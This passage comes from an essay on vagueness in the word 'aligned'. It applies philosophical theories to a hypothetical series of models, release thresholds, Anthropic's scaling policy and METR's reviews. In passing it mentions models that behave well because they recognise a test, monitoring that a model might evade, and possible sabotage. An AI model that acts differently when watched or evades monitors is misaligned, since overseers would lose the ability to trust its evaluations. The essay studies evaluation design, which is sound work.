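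Marra separates a question of logic from a question of meaning. Łukasiewicz's logic determines which statements follow from others, but doesn't assign a degree to any particular statement about the world. Someone can prove that 190 small losses may add up to 1 without knowing the degree for M60. The claim that this degree is exactly 0.74 is a separate and very strong assumption, because it rules out every other value. So the objection doesn't undermine the diagnosis of the sorites, but Marra doesn't claim to answer the objection, and an evaluator who reports 0.74 still needs to justify the number.

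Smith answers that no single assignment of degrees is correct, because speakers' use of "aligned" is compatible with many, perhaps including both the straight-line and the doubling formulas. This closely resembles the supervaluationist's view that many cut-offs are acceptable, except that on each of Smith's assignments the degree of truth changes gradually. The answer is convincing, but it makes degrees much less attractive to evaluators, who no longer have one number to report.

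Degrees of truth also put every statement in a single order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two reddish patches that differ in hue, brightness or saturation, where it may be impossible to say which is redder. The hypothetical models P and Q pose the same problem because they fail in different ways. If every lapse counts equally, P has 120 lapses and Q has 105, and the straight-line formula gives P a degree of 0.42 and Q a degree of 0.50. If misleading a user counts double, the same formula gives P 0.37 and Q 0.13. Verities have this problem too, because they are also single numbers. Smith can say that both assignments are acceptable, so neither "P is aligned" nor "Q is aligned" is the truer statement. Fermüller similarly says that if a man is rather nice and rather small, it would be odd to insist that one description must be truer than the other, or that they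 must be exactly equally true.

### What to report about M60

A degree theorist would want an evaluator to report M60's 60 lapses in 10,000 runs, the setting in which they happened, and a rough range for the degree to which "M60 is aligned" is true. If the straight-line and doubling formulas mark the limits of what is acceptable, the range is 0.40 to 0.74. She should explain how she arrived at the range and report any uncertainty about the number of lapses separately. She can add without qualification that "aligned" is truer of M50 than of M60, because both formulas give M50 a higher degree.

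She shouldn't call a model aligned whenever the degree reaches 0.5, because on the straight-line formula that would put a sharp boundary between M105 and M106. Smith calls a statement that is at least 0.5 true "assertion-grade", but he also allows assertions to come in degrees.

An evaluator can't use a benchmark score directly as a degree of alignment. To convert the table's scores for models between M10 and M200 into degrees, the evaluator has to subtract 98 and divide by 1.9. Those numbers depend on judgements about which models are clearly aligned and which clearly aren't, and benchmark data can't supply those judgements. The conversion also works only for one set of tests. If the developer adds 10,000 easy runs in which M60 does nothing wrong, M60's score rises from 99.4 to 99.7, and the same conversion gives 0.89 instead of 0.74, although the model hasn't changed.

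Another problem with composite scores, which combine several tests, is that they are usually averages. Suppose a model scores 99 for honesty, 99 for respecting limits and 60 for avoiding harm, which averages to 86. If a score of 60 means that the model clearly does too much harm, the claim "it is honest, respects limits and avoids harm" is wholly false, however high the other two scores are.

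## Deciding about a model that is neither clearly aligned nor clearly not

Suppose a developer has a policy of releasing a model only if it is aligned, and it has just finished M60. The epistemicist's probability that M60 is aligned (with equal weight on every cut-off), the supervaluationist's share of cut-offs on which M60 counts as aligned, and the degree to which "M60 is aligned" is true (on the straight-line formula) are all 0.74. Could the choice of theory ever change what the developer does?

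The choice among the three theories of vagueness often couldn't change the decision about a borderline model such as M60. If the policy is "release only if clearly aligned", the developer should withhold M60 on all three theories, because nobody can know that M60 is aligned, and the claim that it is aligned is neither supertrue nor wholly true. If the policy is "release unless clearly not aligned", the developer may release M60 on all three. The decision in these cases depends on where the policy places the burden of proof. The theories lead to different choices only in more complicated decisions.

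### Where the three figures part

Suppose the policy also requires the model's weights to be secure against theft, and the claim that they are secure is also borderline, at 0.74. Suppose too that the two claims are independent, so that fixing the cut-off for "aligned" would reveal nothing about the cut-off for "secure". An epistemicist multiplies the probabilities and gets about 0.55 for "M60 is aligned and secure". A supervaluationist gets the same figure, because both claims are true on about 55% of the pairs of cut-offs. But on the usual degree rule, an "and" statement is as true as its less true half, so the figure stays at 0.74. A board that releases models at 0.7 or above would therefore release M60 on the degree rule but withhold it on the other two theories.

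With five such conditions, the figures are 0.22 and 0.74. The usual degree rule seems wrong for this purpose. It gives 0.74 to a model that is borderline on all five conditions and also to one that is borderline on a single condition and clearly meets the other four. (Edgington's verities multiply, so a degree theorist can avoid this result by adopting her rule.)

The theories can also differ on what a policy's wording requires. A policy could be worded as "count the aligned models" or as "count the models of which it is true that they are aligned". Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, points out that such seemingly identical instructions are not equivalent if borderline claims are neither true nor false. His example is a bower bird that wants as many blue objects as possible and has to choose between making one blue object and two borderline blue ones.

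A developer could face the same choice. Suppose a fund pays $1 million for each model that it is true to call aligned, and the developer can build either one model with M5's record or two with M60's. If truth is supertruth, the one model earns $1 million and the pair earns nothing. If the fund pays in proportion to the degree of truth, the pair earns about $1.47 million. On the epistemicist view, the pair earns either $2 million or nothing, and its expected payment is again $1.47 million. To maximize its expected income, the developer should therefore build the one model if the first theory is true and the pair if either of the other two is. *Ethical Vagueness and Practical Reasoning* (2017) draws a similar conclusion about ethics in general, that people should maximize expected moral value but which action does this depends on which theory of vagueness is true.

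Even an epistemicist has to decide whether not knowing the cut-off is like not knowing a fact about M60 or is ignorance of what is valuable. In the first case, she can weight the outcomes by their probabilities. In the second, Williams thinks her ignorance should not affect what she ought to do, so she would have no use for the 0.74. Williams is inclined to think the ignorance is factual but knows of no compelling argument either way.

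### Rules for borderline cases

The policy forbids releasing a model that isn't aligned but never forbids withholding one. Suppose the developer has also signed a contract to deliver M60 to a customer if M60 is aligned. Then releasing M60 is wrong on the 50 cut-offs from 11 to 60, and withholding it is wrong on the 140 cut-offs from 61 to 200.

| Rule | Policy alone | Policy and contract |
|---|---|---|
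| Do only what is right on every acceptable cut-off | Withhold | No option qualifies |
| Do anything that is right on at least one | Either | Either |
| Do what is right on the largest share | Withhold | Release |

The strict rule works well for the policy alone, where withholding is always safe. Once there is a contract, the rule forbids both options even though the developer has to choose one. Williams argues that a decision rule should give advice people can follow, and that "do neither" fails this test, unlike "do either".

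The lenient rule always leaves an option open but seems to allow too much. In another of Williams's examples, someone who has promised to bring the bower bird something blue has a blue spoon and a greenish-bluish fork. The rule allows the fork, although the spoon is obviously the right choice. It would also let a developer that had promised an aligned model deliver M60 even if M5 was ready and equally useful.

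The largest-share rule correctly favours M5 over M60, and M60 over M400. Williams thinks a version of it is the best rule for degree theorists. But the rule doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. With the contract in place, it requires the developer to release M60 even if a wrongful release would do a thousand times more damage than a wrongful refusal. Williams concedes that the corresponding rule for ordinary uncertainty is known to fail.

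### Is compromise allowed?

Maximizing expected value takes account of how bad a mistake would be. Suppose there is no contract, but the developer has promised the public that it will release only aligned models. It could also release M60 only to a few customers, those who would gain most from it and mind least about a broken promise. The values in this table are invented and include the value of keeping the promise.

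| Option | Value if M60 is aligned | Value if it isn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 | −20 | 2.1 |
| Limited release | 6 | −4 | 3.4 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An epistemicist who treats the cut-off as an unknown fact will choose the limited release. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) would rule out that choice, because it works with a supervaluationist picture and assumes that an option is permissible only if it is best on at least one precisification. Full release is best if the cut-off is 61 or more, withholding is best if it is lower, and a limited release is never best.

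Williams's own example is a patient who is a borderline case of being alive. The hospital can provide excellent but expensive treatment, mediocre but cheap treatment, or none. If the doctors merely didn't know whether the patient was alive, the cheap treatment might be a sensible hedge. But if the patient is borderline, Williams rules out the cheap treatment because it isn't the best option for either a living patient or a dead one.

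This objection doesn't apply to a developer that faces ordinary uncertainty because it doesn't know how often its model misbehaves. For that developer, a limited release can reduce the possible harm while providing evidence. The developer of M60 already has that evidence. Real developers usually face both ordinary uncertainty and vagueness, and Williams accepts that they would need a theory that combines the two.

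He proposes a rule called Randomize for choosing between full release and withholding. The developer picks at random, with probabilities that match the shares of precisifications, and so would release M60 with a probability of 0.74. These probabilities depend on how the cut-offs are spaced, so they are as arbitrary as that spacing.

The choice limits later ones. Releasing M60 rules out the cut-offs from 11 to 60, so the developer can't refuse to release M50 next year on the ground that it isn't aligned. The chance of releasing M140 rises from 0.32 to 0.43, as does the verity of the claim that M140 is aligned under Edgington's rule. Without this constraint, the developer could pay to launch M60 on a lenient cut-off and pay again to withdraw it the next day on a strict one, which is worse on every cut-off than never launching it.

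The constraint also predicts how a review board would behave if it went through the series one model at a time. A board that had passed M149 would have a 50/51, or 98%, chance of passing M150, compared with 26% for a board that started with M150. This fits the pressure people feel to keep giving the same answer in a sorites series. Williams also mentions that people who finally change their answer often take back their last few answers too, which fits the prediction less well.

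The philosopher Adam Elga found a more serious problem. Suppose somebody offers the developer one point to wait a month before choosing between full release and withholding. The developer should accept, because it gains a point and both options stay open. But it knows that it will then choose at random. On the cut-offs where M60 is aligned, waiting is worth 0.74 × 10 + 1, or about 8.4 points, which is less than the 10 points for releasing M60 now. On the other cut-offs, waiting is worth about −13.7 points, less than the 0 points for withholding it now. Waiting is not the best option on any cut-off, so the rule seems to forbid the developer from accepting the offer.

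Williams's boldest reply is that deciding about a borderline case involves forming a belief, so a developer that releases M60 makes up its mind that M60 is aligned. The developer can also assume that it will act rationally next month, releasing M60 on the cut-offs where M60 is aligned and withholding it on the others. Waiting is then worth 11 on the first kind of cut-off and 1 on the second, and is the best option on both. The drawback is that, on each cut-off, the developer must be certain which choice it will make, even though it knows that the choice is a matter of chance.

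The reply doesn't help a developer that would rather toss a weighted coin now. The coin offers the same odds as waiting and choosing at random, but Williams's theory still forbids it because tossing it involves no later judgement. Williams calls this preference for making the decision oneself "both intriguing and puzzling", and counts it as a feature of his theory. For a company, it looks more like a defect, since outsiders can check a coin toss more easily than a board's beliefs.

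Susanna Rinard's decision rule, as Williams applies it to these cases, implies only that it is indeterminate what the developer should do. That may be true, but the developer still has to do something. Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, propose that permissible options maximize expected utility relative to permissible preferences. They intend this view to cover people who think an indeterminate theory of value may be correct. On this view, the limited release could be permissible again if some permissible preference lies between those that favour full release and those that favour withholding.

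The most useful part of Williams's account does not depend on the random choice. In his 2017 paper he argues that anyone who criticizes a developer for releasing M60 has to take a side on the borderline question, so a neutral critic has no grounds to complain. The developer should still feel uneasy, because the process that led it to release M60 could just as easily have led it to refuse. It can act rightly by a reliable method only in a clear case, so it has good reason to deliver M5 instead when it can.

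### Dropping the word

All of this might be unnecessary if the developer stopped asking whether M60 is aligned. M60 takes about six unsanctioned actions in every 1,000 high-stakes runs. Suppose each action does $1,000 of harm on average, counting everyone it affects, and 1,000 runs are worth $10,000 to the people who use them. M60 then produces a net benefit of $4,000 per 1,000 runs, and M61 produces $3,900. Learning whether M60 is aligned would not change either figure.

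The same method takes account of what the model is for, since a lapse usually costs less in a draft letter than in a live system. It can also compare models that fail in different ways, such as P and Q, by pricing each kind of lapse separately. The break-even point at M100 comes from the prices, and a small mistake about it does little damage, since releasing M101 would lose only $100 per 1,000 runs. But under the policy "release only if aligned", one lapse in 10,000 runs can decide whether anyone gets to use the model. On this argument, a well-informed developer doesn't need the word "aligned", which is what the philosophers are disagreeing about.

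The argument is convincing for a developer that knows all the relevant harms and benefits and has made no commitments. But if a policy, contract or law uses the word "aligned", its borderline cases matter. Williams gives the example of a contract to install a water main safely. Even if morality contained no vague terms, the builder would have a duty whose limits depend on what counts as "safe". Similarly, a developer that has promised to release only aligned models may break its promise by releasing M60, even if everyone gains. It could count a broken promise as a reason against release, but whether it would be breaking the promise depends on whether M60 is aligned. It could specify a numerical threshold in its next contract, but it can't change the current one without the other party's agreement.

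The values assigned to the possible outcomes may be vague as well. An unsanctioned action might delete records, expose a private message or deceive a stranger, and there is no exact number of saved work hours that would make up for each of these harms. Williams (2016), in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, treats choices between conflicting values as choices under indeterminacy, an idea he takes from the philosopher John Broome. Someone donating a bag of goods may know exactly how much good it would do for an arts charity and for a homeless charity, but there may still be no fact about how much art is worth one night of shelter. The philosopher Ruth Chang denies that such cases are vague. She thinks the options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable although neither is better and they aren't equally good.

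Suppose the acceptable prices for an unsanctioned action run from $500 to $3,000. Releasing M60 gains $7,000 per 1,000 runs at the lowest price and loses $8,000 at the highest. M5 is worth releasing at every acceptable price, and M400 at none. The developer therefore still has clear and borderline cases, even though it never used the word "aligned". A court that weighs costs to decide whether someone was negligent can face the same difficulty. Dropping the word helps only where people can agree on the prices, and they may disagree because the people who profit from M60 may not be the people whose records it deletes.

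### Why deliberate?

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz argue that no formula can settle what it means for an AI system to be safe. They match each of three views of vagueness with the assumptions about values that they think researchers have drawn from it, and with the kind of feedback those researchers prefer.

| View of vagueness | Assumption about values | Preferred feedback |
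|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism: there is a sharp boundary, which people may not know | Options have a correct ranking, even if nobody fully knows it | Preference learning: working out what people want from what they do |
| Ontic incomparabilism: nothing in the world favours one boundary over another | Values are many and have no common measure | Refusal: rejecting a system as unsuitable |
| Semantic indeterminism: a boundary is only as definite as a community's agreement about it | Definitions are fuzzy and differ between communities | Equitable outcomes: checking for bias between groups |

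They find each kind of feedback inadequate alone. Preference learning works badly when people's behaviour is hard to observe, or when observing it would require surveillance. Refusal can stop a harmful system, but it is unclear how refusal alone could lead to a fairer society. Measures of bias rely on competing definitions of fairness, and somebody still has to choose which definition to use.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz take the term "hard choices" from Chang, who uses it for choices between options that are on a par. Chang had a single person in mind, but Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz treat these choices as political because an AI system affects many people with different interests and unequal power. They say more data can help a system learn some norms, but where no agreed standard exists yet, people have to create one. They conclude that the people affected should deliberate about what a system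 is for and how well it must perform, and should be able to object, reopen the question or leave. If the disagreement persists, not building the system should remain an option. They describe deliberation as both the goal of AI safety and a procedure for achieving it.

The pairing with epistemicism is the weakest part of the argument. According to the paper, epistemicism implies that more information may help reveal where a boundary is or where people could draw it. But Williamson denies that anyone can find the boundary by gathering more information. Learning that nearly everyone prefers M50 to M60 would not locate it, and neither would their agreement that M50 is aligned if M60 is. The paper's claim about information fits Kerr and Scharp's technological epistemicism much better.

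Epistemicism also doesn't imply that options have a complete ranking. An epistemicist holds that "P is more aligned than Q" is either true or false, but she can consistently add that it is false, that "Q is more aligned than P" is false too, and that P and Q aren't equally aligned. The paper's account of semantic indeterminism also has a problem. Its example is Persians and Romans who confidently use different cut-offs for "heap", but a difference between two communities doesn't explain why a single community or speaker has borderline cases.

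One possible reply is that the paper is describing how AI researchers think, since it says they derived these assumptions "unreflectively". In any case, the argument for deliberation works without the pairing, because it needs only the claims that the facts about M60 don't determine whether to release it and that the people who bear the risk should have a say.

Deliberation can produce a policy, though it can't discover an unknowable cut-off either. If the people affected agree that the developer should release only models with fewer than 50 lapses in 10,000 runs, the developer has to withhold M60. But somebody first has to decide who takes part. The paper asks developers to "include sufficient perspectives", and "sufficient" has borderline cases too. A customer clearly has a stake if M60 can change their live systems, but someone who once emailed that customer is a less clear case.

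## Setting and reading evaluation thresholds

A developer that has agreed to release only models with fewer than 50 lapses in 10,000 runs still has to find out whether its new model qualifies. In the series from M0 to M1000, everyone knows how often each model misbehaves, but real evaluators have to estimate the rate from a limited number of runs. The lapses they count are also only a stand-in for the harm they worry about.

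Setting and applying a threshold takes four steps. First, the developer chooses a proxy, something it can measure in place of what it cares about, such as the share of test runs with an unsanctioned action. Second, it chooses a cut-off on that proxy. Third, it runs the model repeatedly to get a sample. Fourth, it decides whether the result is a pass, and what to do if it isn't. Because "aligned" is vague, it doesn't settle which lapses to count in the first step or how many are too many in the second. The third step introduces sampling error. Readers can miss both problems when they see only a single figure such as "0.6%".

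An exact proxy can still be a poor one. Some statutes, for example, rely on the amount of computing power used to train a model, which is easy to add up but is weak evidence of how the model behaves.

### How many clean runs are enough?

If a model misbehaves at rate *p* and the runs are independent, its chance of completing *n* runs without misbehaving is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When that chance is below 5%, a developer who sees *n* clean runs can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*. Showing that the rate is below 2% takes 149 clean runs, because 0.98^149 is just under 0.05, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

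These two rates are the lenient and strict ends of the borderline region. At $100 a run, testing would cost the developer $14,900 at the lenient end and $299,500 at the strict end, a twentyfold difference that arises because the meaning of "aligned" is unsettled.

Neither test sorts models very well. M60 has a 41% chance of passing the short test, while M5, which is clearly aligned, has only a 22% chance of passing the long one, which allows no lapses. If the developer allowed one lapse, it would need about 4,740 runs to support the same conclusion, and M5's chance of passing would rise only to 31%.

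More runs reduce sampling error but not vagueness. An evaluator who counts 60 lapses in 10,000 runs can be 95% confident that the true rate is between about 46 and 77 in 10,000. If she counts 6,000 lapses in a million runs, that range narrows to about 58 to 62 in 10,000, but the acceptable cut-offs still extend from 11 to 200.

Measurement error can be much larger than this. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's confidence interval for the length of task that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper limit was hard to estimate because the model had solved some of the hardest problems in METR's test suite. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." A set of harder problems would narrow the interval.

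The calculations above also assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use. If a developer gets its 2,995 runs by repeating 30 prompts about a hundred times each, it may have learned little more than it would have from 30 runs. And if the model behaves well because it recognizes the test, repeating the same test won't reveal that.

### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic is a useful case because it has published its doubts about its own thresholds. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, began in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of capability, for example in helping to create dangerous weapons, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. These capability thresholds concern what a model can do, so a perfectly aligned model could exceed one.

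When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it explained that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company was unsure whether they had passed it. In biology, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models become available before such studies finish. It called this situation a "zone of ambiguity".

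Most of this zone seems to come from ignorance about the models, which a larger and faster trial could reduce. But some of it comes from vagueness. One of the company's current thresholds concerns systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make certain weapons. Suppose a perfect trial found that 30 of 100 novices completed a dangerous step with the model's help and 20 of 100 without it. Everyone would know how much the model helped but could still disagree about whether the help was significant.

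When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. This makes sense whether the uncertainty comes from ignorance or vagueness, since the company doesn't have to work out which. But Anthropic acknowledged that a company unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking competitors and governments to act. The approach also depends on the company being able to implement the stricter safeguards, and Anthropic thought those it had outlined for higher levels might be impossible without collective action.

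The company had similar trouble with a threshold for AI that automates AI research and development (R&D). In February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The existing tests had become too easy for the model. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if those 16 were a random sample and had all answered "no" to a question, as many as one in six of their colleagues might have answered "yes".

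METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating R&D was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own evaluations. Anthropic's verdict was therefore probably right, even though its argument was weak.

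### Double what, and compared with what?

Anthropic has since made the R&D threshold more exact. Version 3.0 of the policy described AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, which took effect in April 2026, specified the rate of improvement. The distinction matters because researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily make progress twice as fast. Version 3.1 still left open which cases are close enough to a doubling and what baseline to compare them with.

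Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still the latest version in November, goes further by giving an example. In a normal year, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each increase threefold, for a ninefold scale-up in total. Doubling the rate of progress would mean an 81-fold scale-up in one year. The threshold is met only if the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling compared with its fastest extended progress without significant AI contributions to research, and if it is plausible that automation is responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. The example makes "double" fairly exact, but "significant", "plausible" and "substantial" remain vague.

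A very close case soon arose. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated from the private version that it was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that it hadn't.

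A factor of 1.97 is below a threshold of 2, but the same data would give a factor of 2 if the baseline rate of progress were 1.5% lower. The baseline depends on which years count as free of "significant" AI contributions, and that word has borderline cases. A threshold with an exact number can therefore still be vague, because the quantity compared with that number is vague.

Measurement error was an even bigger problem. In November, METR published a broader assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR estimated roughly a doubling in speed, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. If a normal year brought a ninefold scale-up, as in Anthropic's example, that interval would imply a yearly scale-up of between 17-fold and 729-fold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of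 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Commentators compared the new pace with different things. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, while Mowshowitz gave the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report and the policy's wording that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. (She works at METR but was not involved in the investigation.)

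On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it announced in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. As Zinner points out, both can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. It is reasonable to consider expectations, since benchmark results lag behind the research that produced them. But outsiders can't check this forecast, because the filing didn't specify which models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

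Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Since version 3.1, the policy has made clear that the company can pause even when no threshold requires it.

### From capability to alignment

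A threshold for alignment would have most of the same problems. The developer would need a proxy and a baseline, and words like "significant" would be as vague in a rule about misbehaviour as they are in one about weapons. But while one success shows that a model can do a difficult task, one instance of good behaviour shows very little about whether it will always behave well, which is why the developer above needed 2,995 clean runs. The developer would also have to weigh different kinds of lapse against each other.

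The precautionary approach to dangerous capabilities applies only partly to misalignment. A company that can't rule out a dangerous capability can restrict access to it. If the company can't rule out misalignment, it can limit what the model is allowed to do and monitor it more closely, but the monitoring may fail if the model is good at evading it.

Anthropic's own policy sets a threshold for misalignment risk rather than for alignment. The threshold covers AI systems that are heavily relied on, have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have "moderate capacity" for independent action and subterfuge, such that they could plausibly commit serious sabotage. A perfectly aligned model could meet this threshold. When a model meets it, the policy recommends that the developer make a strong argument that the model won't commit such sabotage. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings"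 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the argument that Anthropic gave. This approach seems sensible, because a company can decide when it owes an argument without first deciding whether the model is aligned. However, "moderate capacity" still has borderline cases.

### The release sorites

Developers often compare a new model with the one before it. Suppose a developer approves any model that has at most five more lapses in 10,000 runs than the last model it approved. It starts with M5, then approves M10, then M15. After 39 such steps it approves M200, which is clearly not aligned, and after 199 it approves M1000. Each approval looks harmless because the model is so similar to the last one.

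This procedure puts the sorites argument into practice. Someone who follows the argument to M1000 can see that the conclusion is false and look for the mistake, but a review board following the procedure gets no such warning because it never considers the whole series at once. By M200, its members may also have come to think of M195 as normal.

Testing makes the problem worse. The developer would need about 390,000 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between M60 and M65 at the usual significance level. With any realistic number of runs, it will probably find "no significant difference" at every release. Comparing M65 with M5 takes only about 1,500 runs of each, because the difference is twelve times as large and M5 has so few lapses.

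The remedy is to compare every new model with a fixed baseline. If the developer keeps M5 as the reference and allows at most 20 more lapses than M5 had, it can approve M25 but not M30, no matter how many models it has released since M5.

Anthropic has used fixed baselines, which do not move when a new model comes out, in several places. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In version 3.4, the threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a team could use the model to do what would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. A footnote explains "otherwise" as, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without that footnote, a developer could argue that each model added little to what its predecessor already offered.

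The R&D threshold works similarly. If the company compared each year's pace only with the year before, progress could speed up by half every year without ever doubling from one year to the next. After two years, it would be 2.25 times as fast as at the start. Comparing the current pace with that of a period before AI contributed much prevents this.

Other parts of the policy allow some drift. Between regular risk reports, Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. A system card can count as such an analysis, so the reference point for "significantly more capable" may move with every release. The regular reports, due every three to six months, limit the effect of this drift because they must assess the absolute level of risk.

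A similar sorites can arise across companies. Each developer may argue that its model adds little to the risk already posed by competitors' models, and each argument may be correct even as the total risk keeps growing. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 comparison of company policy with British government guidance, noted that some of Anthropic's early thresholds were relative, such as a tentative one that compared the risk of misuse with AI to the risk without it. That baseline excludes AI altogether, so it doesn't rise as competitors release stronger models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, however, allows the company to cite the risks from competitors' models. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

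A fixed baseline stops the drift but doesn't determine how far from the baseline is too far. The developer that allowed 20 extra lapses could have allowed 19 or 21. Baselines can also become outdated. A test that M5 nearly failed may be so easy for later models that the developer learns nothing from their results, and it then has to run M5 on new tests to keep the comparison fair.

### One line, a buffer, warning levels or a panel

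A threshold can take several forms. In this table, the single line is at 50 lapses in 10,000 runs. With the buffer, the line stays at 50, but the developer may release only models with fewer than 25 lapses. The warning levels are at 11, 50 and 200. The middle band runs from 11 to 199.

| Design | M5 | M40 | M60 | M400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | Release | Release | Withhold | Withhold |
| Buffer | Release | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
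| Warning levels | Release | Release with extra monitoring | Release to selected customers only | Withhold |
| Middle band | Release | Panel decides | Panel decides | Withhold |

A supervaluationist can defend the single line as one acceptable precisification among many, as long as the developer presents it as a choice. An epistemicist can accept it too, though she will think it almost certainly misses the real cut-off. The line's great advantage is that outsiders can check it. Anthropic once reported finishing a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, although it thought the risk was minimal. Nobody had to debate whether three days was a significant delay. The company then clarified how to measure the interval and extended it to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush the tests.

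A developer can game a single threshold by repeating the test and reporting only the best result. M200 has about a 5% chance of getting through 149 runs without a lapse, so running the test 14 times gives the developer about an even chance of at least one clean record to report. The developer can also train the model on situations that resemble the test, or change the threshold when a model is about to cross it. Selective reporting is easy to prevent if the developer has to announce in advance how many tests it will run and then report all of them, but training to the test is harder to detect.

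Epistemicism gives the clearest support for a buffer, as a margin around the unknowable cut-off, but that margin would put the limit at 11, not 25. Most real buffers instead allow for measurement error or for what a model might learn between tests. Anthropic's first policy included one meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024, the company admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, and that it couldn't predict one with confidence using its techniques. It had relied on rough predictions instead.

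A buffer is also easy to weaken. When a model reaches 30 lapses, the developer can say the "real" threshold is 50 and treat further lapses up to that number as acceptable. Attaching the consequences to 30 and never mentioning 50 would be safer, but the buffer would then just be a stricter threshold.

Warning levels suit a degree theorist because restrictions tighten as "this model is aligned" becomes less true. On the straight-line formula, the statement is about 0.84 true of M40 and 0.74 true of M60, and M60 gets the tighter restrictions. The levels also have sharp boundaries, but crossing one has a smaller effect than crossing the single threshold. Moving from M49 to M50 changes who can use the model, whereas under the single threshold it determines whether anyone can.

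Warning levels are especially useful when a threshold describes something nobody can test directly. No company can ethically test whether its model would help a team build and use a novel weapon from start to finish, so anyone who wants to conclude that the model hasn't reached the threshold can point to a single untested step. An earlier level could depend on something the company can measure, such as how much time the model saves a trained biologist on one difficult step. Anthropic says in version 3.4 that it may make sense to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated R&D, with less demanding safeguards. But a developer may attach trivial duties to the early levels, or keep inserting new levels so that its model never reaches the one with serious consequences.

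The middle band comes closest to the supervaluationist's classification. M5 passes and M400 fails automatically, and a panel decides the cases in between. If the panel passes M60, it must also pass M50 but need not pass M61, so it can stop a release sorites at any point. The edges of the band are vague, but misplacing an edge slightly matters less than misplacing a single pass/fail line, because if M10 goes to the panel by mistake, the panel can still pass it.

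Whoever controls the panel can game this design by choosing friendly members or withholding evidence from them. Anthropic's policy guards against some of this. Outside reviewers of its risk reports must have no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve them. But the chief executive and another senior officer make the final decision about whether the assessment is adequate. Unless the Trust requests it, outside review is mandatory only when a significantly redacted report covers a model that the company itself has judged to cross the R&D threshold. In a borderline case, the company's own judgment can therefore determine whether an outsider has to check it. Anthropic invited METR to review its reports before the policy required outside review, but a less willing developer could use the same wording to avoid it.

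A developer can also use a panel to avoid testing. If it runs a model 200 times and finds one lapse, the true lapse rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 275 in 10,000, so the model may be clearly aligned, borderline or clearly not aligned. The panel should send the model back for more runs. It should decide cases like M60, which had 6,000 lapses in a million runs.

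## Vague claims in safety cases

A panel deciding about M60 will also want to know why the developer thinks the model is safe to release. The developer might argue that most lapses do little damage and that monitoring will catch the rest. This argument becomes a safety case when the developer sets it out in full, with evidence for each step. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries from car-making to health care have since adopted them. While a threshold may contain one or two vague words, a safety case can contain dozens, and whether its argument works depends on how they fit together.

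### The parts of a safety case

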